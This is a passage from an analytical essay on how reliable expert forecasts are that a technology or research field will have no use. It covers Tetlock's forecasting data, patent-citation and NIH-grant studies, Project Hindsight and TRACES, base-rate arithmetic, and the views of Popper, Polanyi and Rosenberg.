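Kokotajlo's 2% is a share of inventions, whereas the failure rate is a share of forecasts, and the two can differ widely. Suppose again that experts made 10,000 dismissals and 100 failed, and that each failure concerned a different one of the 200 most important inventions. A historian of those inventions would find that experts had dismissed half of them, and might conclude that the experts were hopeless. Somebody who read through all the old dismissals would find 99% of them correct. The 1% failure rate is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to believe a particular dismissal.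 But if the government wants to know whether experts will warn it of the next great invention, the relevant figure is the half that they missed.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a related point with a twenty-sided die. A player waiting to roll a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will always put the average wait at fifty years, even the year before it arrives. Experts can therefore look badly wrong just before every invention without having misjudged anything.

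That defence covers only forecasters who give fifty years as an average. With a 2% chance each year, the technology has about a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and only a 36% chance of taking more than fifty. A forecaster who said flatly that "men will not fly for fifty years" would be wrong nearly two times in three.

Kokotajlo suggested looking up what experts had said before each of the jumps in progress that AI Impacts collected. His group had picked the jumps by how far they departed from earlier trends, so the sample would still lean towards surprises, but less than Ord's and Yudkowsky's does. It would show how often experts miss an invention, but not how often their dismissals are wrong, because it would leave out everything they dismissed that never arrived.

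### The patent commissioner's quotation

Some of the famous failed forecasts were never made. Collectors of bad predictions like to quote Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, as saying in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Sass (1989), a retired General Electric librarian, describes trying to trace the quotation. He had seen it in advertisements that the TRW Corporation ran in 1985, and he asked the company for its source. TRW sent him to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) cited the other, a 1981 book of facts and fallacies, which gave no source.

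Duell's real report for 1899 suggests that he expected invention to continue. He quoted President McKinley on the nation's need for invention, asked Congress to improve the patent system, and recorded about 3,000 more patents than the year before. According to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, Duell said in 1902 that the new century would make all earlier advances "appear totally insignificant". The line in that title had appeared as a joke in the 1899 almanack of the British humour magazine Punch.

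An older version of the story concerns Henry Ellsworth, who held the same post in the 1840s. In his report for 1843, he wrote that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Sass cites a 1940 investigation by Eber Jeffery, who concluded that this was a rhetorical flourish about the rapid growth in patents. The rest of the report described areas where Ellsworth expected even more patents. When he resigned in 1845, he gave private business as his reason, but later writers claimed he left because nothing remained to invent. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, writes that many researchers have investigated the story and found no significant evidence that either man said there was nothing left to invent.

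Errors like these make experts look worse than they were. An invented quotation adds a failure to the list, and a real one can look more wrong when its qualifications are left out, as Rutherford's were. Hardly anyone has a reason to invent a dismissal that proved correct. The TRW advertisements also quoted the physicist Robert Millikan as ruling out atomic power for ever, and readers could not tell whether that quotation was any more authentic than Duell's.

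### Tetlock's experts

A fairer sample would start with forecasts collected before the outcomes were known. Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from experts for almost twenty years, mostly on political and economic questions. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. For each question, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

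Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of *Superforecasting*. Some accounts give about 28,000, probably because they count each set of three ratings once. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not happen.

The experts' dismissals were informative, though much too confident. One of the three outcomes always happened, so an outcome picked at random would have happened a third of the time. The outcomes the experts gave "no chance" happened 15% of the time, which is still a terrible record for anybody who took "no chance" literally.

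The 15% failure rate does not carry over to research fields, because it depends on the base rate. The dismissals by Tetlock's experts lowered the odds of an event from 1:2 to about 1:5.7, multiplying them by 0.35. Suppose experts with the same skill judged a set of research fields. If 10% of those fields eventually found a use, about 4% of the experts' dismissals would be wrong. If half did, about 26% would be wrong. Nobody knows whether scientists who judge research have the same skill as Tetlock's experts, so these figures only show how much the failure rate can change with the base rate when the forecasters stay the same.

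Tetlock also found that the experts who sounded surest were not the best forecasters. He called people who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who drew on many small ideas foxes. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, according to Collins. Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. If scientists are similar, poorer forecasters will be overrepresented among those who say that a field will never have a use.

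Commentators have often overstated the study's findings. The review of *Superforecasting* repeats the line that experts did little better than a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They write that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields and simple extrapolation, but that the study did not show the experts' forecasts were no better than darts. Nor did it show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, since nearly all its questions had shorter horizons. Another limit, according to Econlib (2005), is that Tetlock asked about controversial matters and so did not test experts on the core findings of their fields. By that argument, his results are more relevant to forecasts like Hardy's than to those of the physicists who dismissed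 cold fusion because it contradicted half a century of nuclear measurements.

Tetlock and colleagues also scored a few much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. These questions are like asking whether a field will prove useful in one way, which is that the usual answer is no. By 2022, when all the outcomes were known, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster for borders as the forecasts reached further ahead. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

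The same authors say that people tend to underestimate how risk adds up, a mistake that would be especially damaging in a forecast of "never". If a field has an independent 1% chance of finding a use each year, its chance over *T* years is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is 18% over twenty years and 63% over a century. A reviewer who rightly sees almost no chance of a use next year may wrongly conclude that there is almost no chance of one ever.

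### Scored technology forecasts

Most technology forecasts that people have scored for accuracy are predictions that something will arrive. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that an expert panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

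Dan Luu, a programmer, took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results. All had poor records. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%, and found several others too vague, or their dates too distant, to score properly. On Luu's figures, a sceptic who said that none of the predictions on Kurzweil's list would come true by their dates would have been right 93% of the time. But Kurzweil himself has claimed an accuracy of 86%, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim, citing the same list. On that figure, the sceptic would have been right only 14% of the time, so the choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of forecaster.

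Luu picked some successful forecasters from memory for comparison, which he acknowledges may have introduced bias. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, whom he scored at 100%. Caplan had mostly made cautious predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. His record shows that betting against bold claims can succeed, but Luu included him because he already had a good record.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, may explain why both optimists and pessimists have failed. It says that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge this better but expect things too soon and are bad at predicting which inventions will make commercial sense. If so, "not within twenty years" should usually be a safer forecast than "impossible", as it was for ALPAC. The essay presents this as an impression from wide reading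 and says that a systematic survey would be valuable. One commenter warned that the survey would need a strict rule for choosing predictions, or it would end up with the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

Muehlhauser found that most old long-range forecasts were worded too vaguely to score. In a passage that Aird quotes, he also complains that believers in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly.

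### The Golden Fleece awards

The Golden Fleece awards could be an unusually good sample. William Proxmire, a US senator from Wisconsin, gave them about once a month from 1975 to 1988 to public spending he considered wasteful, and many went to research. He announced each award at the time, so nobody could have chosen the targets based on how the research turned out. A historian could list every research grant among them, follow each for forty years, and count how many led to something useful. If anyone has done this for the whole series, the result is not widely known.

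The count would still need careful interpretation, because Proxmire was not a scientist and calling a grant wasteful is at most an implied forecast. He gave his first award to the National Science Foundation for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. He objected partly because he predicted that no amount of money would produce an answer anyone believed, and partly because he did not want the answer. The historian would also need to compare his targets with ordinary grants from the same years. If 5% of his targets proved useful, his record would be good if the usual figure was 20%, but poor if it was 2%.

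The Golden Goose awards cannot replace such a count. A group of American scientific organisations and members of Congress founded them in 2012, in response to Proxmire, to honour publicly funded research that sounded odd or obscure and later brought large benefits. One award went to studies of the mating habits of the screwworm fly, a serious livestock pest, which helped the United States get rid of it by releasing sterile males. Because the judges consider only successes, their list would look much the same whether one odd-sounding project in five brings such benefits or one in five thousand.

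No well-known study measures how often forecasts of no use come true. Tetlock scored political forecasts, while Albright and Luu scored mostly hopeful predictions about technology. To measure this properly, a researcher would have to choose a source in advance, such as every advisory report on research that one government received in a given decade, and score every forecast of no use in it. The sample would need to be large. If 1% of such forecasts fail, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a set needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

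## How often research finds a use, and how long it takes

Even without a count of such forecasts, a forecaster can start from a base rate, because several groups have measured how often research finds a use. Their figures range from 1% to 80%, mostly because the groups differed in what they accepted as a use and how long they waited for one.

### Citation chains from papers to patents

The highest figure comes from a 2017 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, which covered 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80% of articles with at least one citation were connected to a later patent. Of the patents, 61% were connected to an earlier article.

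Ahmadpoor and Jones included indirect connections by measuring citation distance, the smallest number of citations that lead from a patent back to an article. The distance is 1 if a patent cites the article, 2 if a patent cites another article that cites it, and so on. Connected articles were typically at a distance of 2 to 4, so most were not cited directly by any patent.

Computer science, nanotechnology and biomaterials are only a few citation links from patents, while mathematics is the field patents are least likely to cite directly. Many mathematics articles still connect to patents through other articles. For example, a theorem about primes might be linked to a patent only through a paper on cryptography, so counting only direct citations would miss the connection.

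The 80% figure excludes articles that nobody cited. If those made up a quarter of the total, 60% of all articles would have a connection.

Chains of citations can also connect articles to patents when no useful idea has passed along them. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019), in *In-Text Patent Citations*, found that US patents had cited about 10% of 3.4 million articles from 244 prominent journals. Suppose that patents cite a tenth of all articles at random, and that ten later articles cite each article. The chance that a patent cites at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A hundred articles cite those ten, and the chance that a patent cites at least one of the hundred is 99.997%. The true chances are lower, because real citations cluster within fields and many articles get fewer than ten. But in a network this dense, three or four steps would still connect most articles to some patent.

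Direct citations are more informative. Articles that patents cited directly were four times as likely as other articles to be among the most cited in their field, and patents that cited research were 52% more likely than other patents to become highly cited.

### What a patent citation does not prove

Even a direct citation does not show that the inventor used the article. American applicants must by law disclose any earlier work they know of that bears on whether their invention is new, and the front page of the patent lists it. Bryan and colleagues explain that this duty covers articles the applicant's lawyer found after the invention was finished, but not a laboratory technique the inventor relied on every day. Inventors are more likely to mention such a technique in the text of the patent, where they have to explain how to make the invention. Only 24% of the articles cited on the front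 page are also cited in the text, and only 31% of those cited in the text also appear on the front page.

*Beyond Patents*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Martin Meyer interviewed inventors of nanoscale technologies and found that few of their ideas had come from academic papers. The inventors did not recognise many of the papers their patents cited, which the article attributes partly to patent examiners adding citations. But Bryan and colleagues report that examiners add only about 5% of front-page citations to academic articles, so the applicants' side probably added most of the unfamiliar papers.

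Counting citations can also miss real uses. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, a preliminary draft by Arts and Melluso, reviews surveys in which 30–65% of the patents that inventors said had relied on research cited no scientific papers. Citations can overstate use too, since inventors in other surveys said that 50–70% of the scientific publications their patents cited had not been important to the invention. Arts and Melluso therefore searched patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". They found at least one such phrase in 95% of the patents that cite no papers. That test is probably too generous, because a patent may mention polypropylene only as one of several possible materials for a lid.

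Some patents cover inventions that never become products, and many useful things are never patented. Nobody patented the Hardy–Weinberg law, for example. Of 170 start-ups worth at least $1 billion in early 2018, only 41% held a patent, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The 80% figure is therefore best read as the share of cited articles that belong to a body of work that eventually led to a patent. It is a poor estimate of the chance that a particular article will be useful.

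### Grants and medicines

In 2017, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat applied a stricter test to 27 years of NIH grants. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Basic research was no less likely than applied research to produce such an article. These are better base rates for a single project than the 80%, because the researchers started from all the grants and counted an article only if a patent cited it directly. Sampat also points out in *Taking Stock* that patents are probably a better guide to innovation in the life sciences than in other fields.

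In 2025 the same three economists and Matt Clancy looked at approved drugs. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, describes how they used old review scores to identify the grants that the NIH would not have made between 1980 and 2007 if its budget had been 40% smaller. They then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* gives the counts:

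| Link to NIH research | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges any NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| Highly linked to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| A patent cites at least one article from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |

The cancer drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada are among the drugs linked to at-risk research, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may*.

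The 51% figure, which headlines favoured, is the weakest evidence in the table. A drug's patents may cite dozens of articles. If they cite just three from NIH grants, and each has a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant, there is a 78% chance that at least one does. The drug might have reached patients without that article, or another funder might have paid for the work. The 14 drugs whose patents acknowledge an at-risk grant are much stronger evidence. They make up about a third of the 40 drugs whose patents acknowledge any NIH money, a strikingly large share for the grants reviewers had ranked lowest. But 14 drugs is few for two-fifths of the NIH's grants over 27 years. The study is good evidence that a large group of unpromising grants will include some that matter, but it gives no reason to expect much from any one of them.

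### Findings that promised a treatment

In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis followed up 101 articles that contained a clear promise of a major application in treating or preventing disease. The articles had appeared in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports that by 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in a randomised trial, and 19 had done well in at least one. Five were in licensed clinical use, and only one was in wide use.

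If the 101 articles were a random sample, finding one success among them means the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. Even 5% is far lower than the articles had led people to hope.

This result is compatible with the patent figures, because an article can contribute to a patent without leading to the treatment it promised, and getting a patent is much easier than developing a widely used medicine. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues looked only for the application that the scientists had promised, not for spin-offs, so their study measures how often research leads to its intended use. A forecaster who predicted, for each promise, that it would not lead to a widely used treatment by 2003 would have been right 100 times out of 101.

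Some findings may have failed for reasons other than their merits. Findings with an industry scientist among the authors were about ten times as likely to reach human trials, which suggests that money and commercial interest mattered. Ioannidis also describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had worked no better in animals than the rest, so some good candidates may never have been tested in humans.

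Others may have needed more time. In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues traced the history of 32 treatments that had become prominent in highly cited clinical studies. For half of them, at least 24 years passed between the first description of the treatment and the first highly cited study. If that delay is typical, a check in 2003 on papers from around 1980 came too early for about half of the eventual successes. A later check might then raise the 1% to about 2%, which is still low.

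### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American agencies disagreed about this in the 1960s, when each traced useful inventions back to the research behind them. The Department of Defense went first, with Project Hindsight. Its teams studied 20 weapons systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, and identified about 700 pieces of research and engineering that had made them possible. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 700, were research not aimed at a practical need.

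The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of such research, then commissioned a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its team traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the videotape recorder. Of the 341 events they identified, 70% were research done without any application in mind. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

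The two studies looked back over different periods. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor and concentrated on work done since 1945, so they covered about 20 years. The TRACES team went back 50 years or more. This difference can greatly change the result. Suppose an innovation depended on six pieces of basic research, finished 50, 40, 32, 28, 25 and 15 years earlier, and four pieces of engineering from the 12 years before it. An investigator who looks back 20 years finds one piece of basic research and all four of engineering, and reports that 20% of the essential work was basic. One who looks back 50 years finds all ten and reports 60%. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who directed Hindsight, accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

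The look-back does not explain everything. Weapons differ from contraceptives, and deciding which events were essential takes a lot of judgment. Each agency also got an answer that suited it. The same problem arose in medicine, where Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported in 1976 that about 40% of the articles essential to later clinical advances had not been clinically oriented. Jonathan Grant and colleagues repeated the exercise with a revised method and classed only 2–21% of the research as basic. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article critical of animal research, quotes them as calling the original method "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

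Tracing a technology back to the research behind it also has no natural stopping point. An investigator who goes back two centuries can correctly trace nearly any electrical device to Michael Faraday, but that does not help anyone judge a grant application.

More importantly for forecasts that a field will have no use, all these investigators started with successes, so they could estimate how much of a useful invention came from basic research, but not how much basic research led to a useful invention. Even if every weapon and every drug depended on basic research, 99% of basic research might still lead to nothing useful.

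### How long the wait is

Estimates of the delay vary for the same reason. Ahmadpoor and Jones found an average of about six years between an article and a patent application that cited it directly, and indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Jones told Kellogg Insight that discoveries become useful in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". But the study's oldest articles were from 1945 and its newest patents from 2015, so the data could not include a delay of more than 70 years. Articles from 2000 could be linked only to patents from the next 15 years, so the average leaves out any longer delays.

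Arts and Melluso studied papers going back to 1901. On average, the papers that patents cited were ten years old, but the scientific ideas that patents reused were 46 years old. Part of the gap arises because old terms become everyday vocabulary, so 46 years probably overstates the wait for a first use. Shorter figures such as ten years probably understate it, because applicants tend to cite recent work and leave out the older research it depends on.

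A patent application also comes well before most people can use the invention, particularly in medicine, where trials may take another decade. *The Translational Value of Preclinical Research*, a review of retinal research, describes the development of new therapies as still slow, with many candidates dropping out.

Because of these delays, the accuracy of a dismissal depends heavily on the period it covers. Given the 24-year median from the 2008 study, a reviewer who dismissed only treatments that were certain to succeed eventually would be right about half the time by saying "not within 24 years", but always wrong by saying "never". Messenger RNA took 36 years to go from the test-tube method of 1984 to a vaccine in public use, and number theory had gone some three centuries before GCHQ used it.

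### A thousand projects and one field

Most of these rates describe single articles, grants or findings, while a forecast of no use covers a whole field. Suppose a field consists of 1,000 projects, each with an independent 0.5% chance of leading to a use. That is half the success rate of the promising medical findings, which seems fair for ordinary projects. The chance that none leads to a use is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the chance of at least one use is 99.3%.

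Somebody who looked at each project separately and called it useless would be right 99.5% of the time, but would almost certainly be wrong to conclude that the whole field was useless. Many experts may make this mistake because they know the individual projects well, are usually right to expect nothing from each one, and become just as confident that nothing will come of the field.

The calculation depends heavily on the projects being independent. Projects in a field share assumptions, and if a central one is false, they all fail. Cold fusion may be such a field. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole field rests on a mistake and no project can succeed, and that otherwise each project has a 0.5% chance, as before. The chance of at least one use then falls to 0.7 × 99.3%, or about 70%.

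| Number of projects | Chance of a use if the field is sound | Chance of a use with a 30% risk of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% |
| 500 | 92% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 70% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 70% |

In the right-hand column, funding more projects soon adds little. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 projects costs five times as much and raises the chance by less than half a percentage point, because all the projects share the remaining risk. A missing complement, such as a computer that nobody can build yet, has a similar effect until it becomes available. If every project needs that computer, a thousand projects are no more likely to succeed this year than ten.

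A confident forecast that a large field will have no use therefore needs an argument about the field as a whole. Reading the papers and seeing no use for any of them is weak support, because the same would probably be true of a field that was about to produce five uses. Good evidence that the effect the papers all depend on does not exist is much stronger support.

The record of a field's projects provides some evidence of whether the field rests on a mistake. If the first 100 projects find no use, the chance that it does rises from 30% to 41%. If the first 1,000 find none, the chance reaches 98.5%. This evidence is weaker when uses take a long time to appear, because a project that has found no use after five years may still find one. A forecaster should therefore give the most weight to the oldest projects.

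### How little one use proves

A single minor use refutes the claim that a field will yield nothing of practical value. In the sound field of 1,000 projects, the expected number of uses is five, but all five could be minor, such as an improved laboratory clamp that a factory adopts. Suppose that only one use in a hundred is important, as a new antibiotic would be. The chance that the field produces at least one important use is then 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A forecast of no important uses would therefore be right about 95% of the time, even though a forecast of no uses at all would almost certainly be wrong.

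Critics of expert pessimism can refute the claim that a field will have no use and then act as if they had refuted the claim that it will have no use worth the money. The forecasters are partly responsible, because they often say the first when they mean the second. If the 1,000 projects cost $500,000 each, the field costs $500 million. Five uses worth $10 million each would return a tenth of that, so a funder who rejected the field because of a forecast of "no use" would have decided sensibly, even though the forecast was false. A 5% chance of one important use worth $20 billion would add $1 billion to the expected return, twice the cost of the field, although there is a 95% chance that the funder would never see that use.

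## Why a field's value is hard to judge in advance

A forecaster who starts from a base rate still has to decide whether a particular field is more or less likely than average to prove useful. The forecasters in the six cases knew their subjects well, but several failed to foresee important uses. Comparing their reasons may show where such judgments go wrong.

### The six cases compared

Hardy and the critics of AI have two rows each, because their claims had different outcomes.

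| Case | What the forecaster doubted | Grounds | Horizon | What was missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | Power from atoms | Proton beams waste nearly all their energy | None, or "ever" in one version | A nucleus that sustains a chain reaction | First reactor after 9 years |
| Hardy, 1940 | Military use of number theory | Nobody had found one | "Many years" | Electronic computers and the idea of a public key | Held for about 33 years |
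| Hardy, 1940 | Military use of relativity | Nobody had found one | "Many years" | Satellites with atomic clocks | Held for 37 years, unless the bomb counts |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Useful automatic translation soon, and the need for it | Poor output, high cost, plenty of translators | None stated | Translated text in digital form and faster computers | Rough free translation after 31 years, fluent after 50 |
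| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | The value of perceptrons with many layers | The simple machine's virtues seemed unlikely to carry over | None | A way to train hidden layers | Wrong within 17 years |
| Lighthill, 1972 | General learning systems | Combinatorial explosion | End of the century | Machines that acquire knowledge on a large scale | Right |
| Grant reviewers, 1990s | Messenger RNA as a medicine (implied) | Fragile, inflammatory, hard to deliver | Unknown | Modified nucleosides and lipid particles | Vaccines in 2020 |
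| Cold fusion panel, 1989 | That the effect was real | Too few neutrons, unreliable heat measurements | None | A repeatable effect | Has held for almost 37 years |

People sometimes mistake evidence against one method for evidence against the whole goal. Rutherford had good evidence against proton beams as a source of power, but people remembered him as ruling out atomic power altogether. Minsky and Papert proved what single-layer perceptrons cannot do, then guessed that machines with more layers would be no better. Lighthill reasoned from programs whose knowledge people had supplied by hand. This mistake explains much of why the forecasts about atoms and neural networks failed. It explains less about ALPAC, which tested systems built on hand-written rules but forecast only that success would not come soon. It doesn't apply to Hardy, who was not judging a method.

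A missing complement could explain every row except the last, though the complement did not always come from another field. Number theory needed computers, which engineers built for other reasons, and machine translation needed records that the Canadian parliament kept for its own purposes. But chemists discovered fission while studying uranium, work that was already part of nuclear research, and Karikó and Weissman themselves discovered the value of modified nucleosides.

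The explanation fits so many cases partly because anything useful today lacked something at an earlier date, so a historian can always find a missing complement afterwards. The explanation helps a forecaster only if somebody can name the complement beforehand, as Landau did in 1934 when he said what kind of neutron reaction would make atomic energy possible. There is also good reason for pessimism when a use needs many complements. If it depends on twelve further discoveries, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving within fifty years, the chance that all twelve arrive in that time is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

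A field can produce useful spin-offs before it reaches its main goal. Neural networks are the best example, since Widrow's work led to better modems long before networks could do what their inventors wanted. In the other cases, it was mostly later readers who overlooked spin-offs, by treating a narrow forecast as a judgment of the whole field. Rutherford was talking only about atoms as a source of power, and the ALPAC report praised the by-products of translation research.

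Only ALPAC clearly misjudged demand. It counted the translations that agencies paid for and overlooked people who would want translations if they were free. Most of the other forecasters doubted that something would work rather than that people would want it.

Cold fusion illustrates none of the four explanations, because so far its dismissal has not proved wrong. Its supporters could still use several of them, by saying that the panel judged one kind of cell but dismissed the goal, or that the failed experiments lacked a necessary condition. The explanations fit this unconfirmed claim almost as well as they fit atomic power, so they don't help much in predicting which dismissals will prove wrong.

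### Has it been safer to doubt an effect than its use?

The one forecast of no effect in the table has held. Where forecasters doubted that there would be uses, uses eventually emerged in every case, though some of those doubts were right for the period the forecasters probably had in mind.

Polanyi also describes simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They seemed to show hydrogen atoms each transferring as much as 100 electron volts of energy to a metal wire. Polanyi thought this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe the result or think the experiments worth repeating. They seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

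Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is a counterexample. He calculated from the flow of heat through the ground that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which ruled out the much greater age that many geologists wanted. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, and the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. His evidence was an indirect calculation about the distant past, whereas the cold fusion panel could rely on the absence of neutrons that should have been streaming out of the cells while people stood beside them. Doubting an effect is probably safer when it would leave obvious traces and competent people have looked for them without success, but nobody has counted enough cases to say how much safer.

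### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason why such forecasts are difficult. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he attacked theories that claim to predict the course of history from laws, Marxism among them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
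2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the attempt to build one is misguided.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper supported this step by arguing that anyone who knew the content of a future discovery would already have made that discovery. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had worked one out separately. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, that proof was meant to show that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

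The argument applies to research fields because their uses often depend on later discoveries. Anyone who says that a field will never have a use is claiming that no future discovery, in any subject, will supply one. An enthusiast who promises a particular use is also predicting future discoveries if that use requires knowledge nobody has yet.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know, when there may be no such answers. The article accepts that history is full of unexpected discoveries, but says that expecting more of them is a good guess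 from experience and not a matter of logic.

The same article mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Landau similarly described the reaction he wanted without knowing which nucleus would provide it. People can know what a discovery would do, and even guess how likely it is, without being able to make it. Popper's argument therefore seems to rule out certainty about a field's distant uses, but not estimates of how likely those uses are.

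Popper said his argument ruled out predictions only as far as new knowledge could affect them, and he accepted forecasts that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Short-term forecasts are therefore much safer than long-term ones. A new medicine usually spends years in trials, so a reviewer can be nearly certain that a molecule first made this month will not be in pharmacies by next summer, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime. A funder can also expect about a tenth of its grants to lead directly to patents, as happened at the NIH, without knowing what the patents will contain.

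### Polanyi on steering research

Popper was concerned with prediction, while Polanyi drew the practical conclusion that nobody can guide science towards useful ends. He was replying to British scientists who wanted to plan research for the public good. In January 1943 their association filled a large London hall and resolved that scientists should no longer do research as an end in itself.

Polanyi called the practical benefits of science "doubly unpredictable", because each scientific step is unpredictable and the benefits are a side effect of those steps. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work alone, few of those pieces will fit together. The helpers work fastest in sight of one another, because each can see what the others have placed and decide what to try next. If a director assigned every move, the group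 would be limited to what one person could see. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results, and nobody knows what the finished picture looks like.

Polanyi also described a much milder attempt at planning. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it "vague and trivial". The society sent out its recommendations a year later, with little apparent effect. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry at Manchester.

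This shows that one group of committees produced poor lists, but not that the task was impossible, as Polanyi thought. His main example of an unforeseeable use, relativity in the atomic bomb, is also weak because relativity contributed so little to making the bomb. The jigsaw argument is better because it explains why a person who knows one part of science thoroughly may still be a poor judge of its uses, which can depend on parts that other people know.

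Polanyi wanted funding to follow scientists' opinion of scientific merit, which for him included whether a claim was plausible. He accepted that they would sometimes suppress original work, and thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. In his view, scientists could reasonably dismiss Lord Rayleigh's result and still have no idea how relativity would be useful.

### Rosenberg on inventions that already work

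The economist Nathan Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that much of the uncertainty about an invention's value remains even after the invention works. His best example is the laser. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for the research behind it, recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the idea, explaining that "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications".

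The laser's value for telephone calls was hard to foresee in the early 1960s because it depended on combining lasers with optical fibre, which was then too crude to carry calls. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first one made of optical fibre, in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. Lasers also found uses in eye surgery, printing, cutting cloth and playing compact discs. Einstein had worked out the underlying physics in 1916, more than forty years before anyone built a laser.

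Rosenberg gives several reasons why people misjudge working inventions:

- **They judge the first version.** The head of IBM saw only a tiny market for computers in the late 1940s, when a computer could fill a room and depend on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. For machines like that, he was not far wrong.
- **They think of the new invention as an aid to the old one.** Marconi expected radio to replace wires where nobody could lay them, such as between ships, and did not think of broadcasting.
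- **They stay with the problem it was built to solve.** Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines. As late as 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken thought it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

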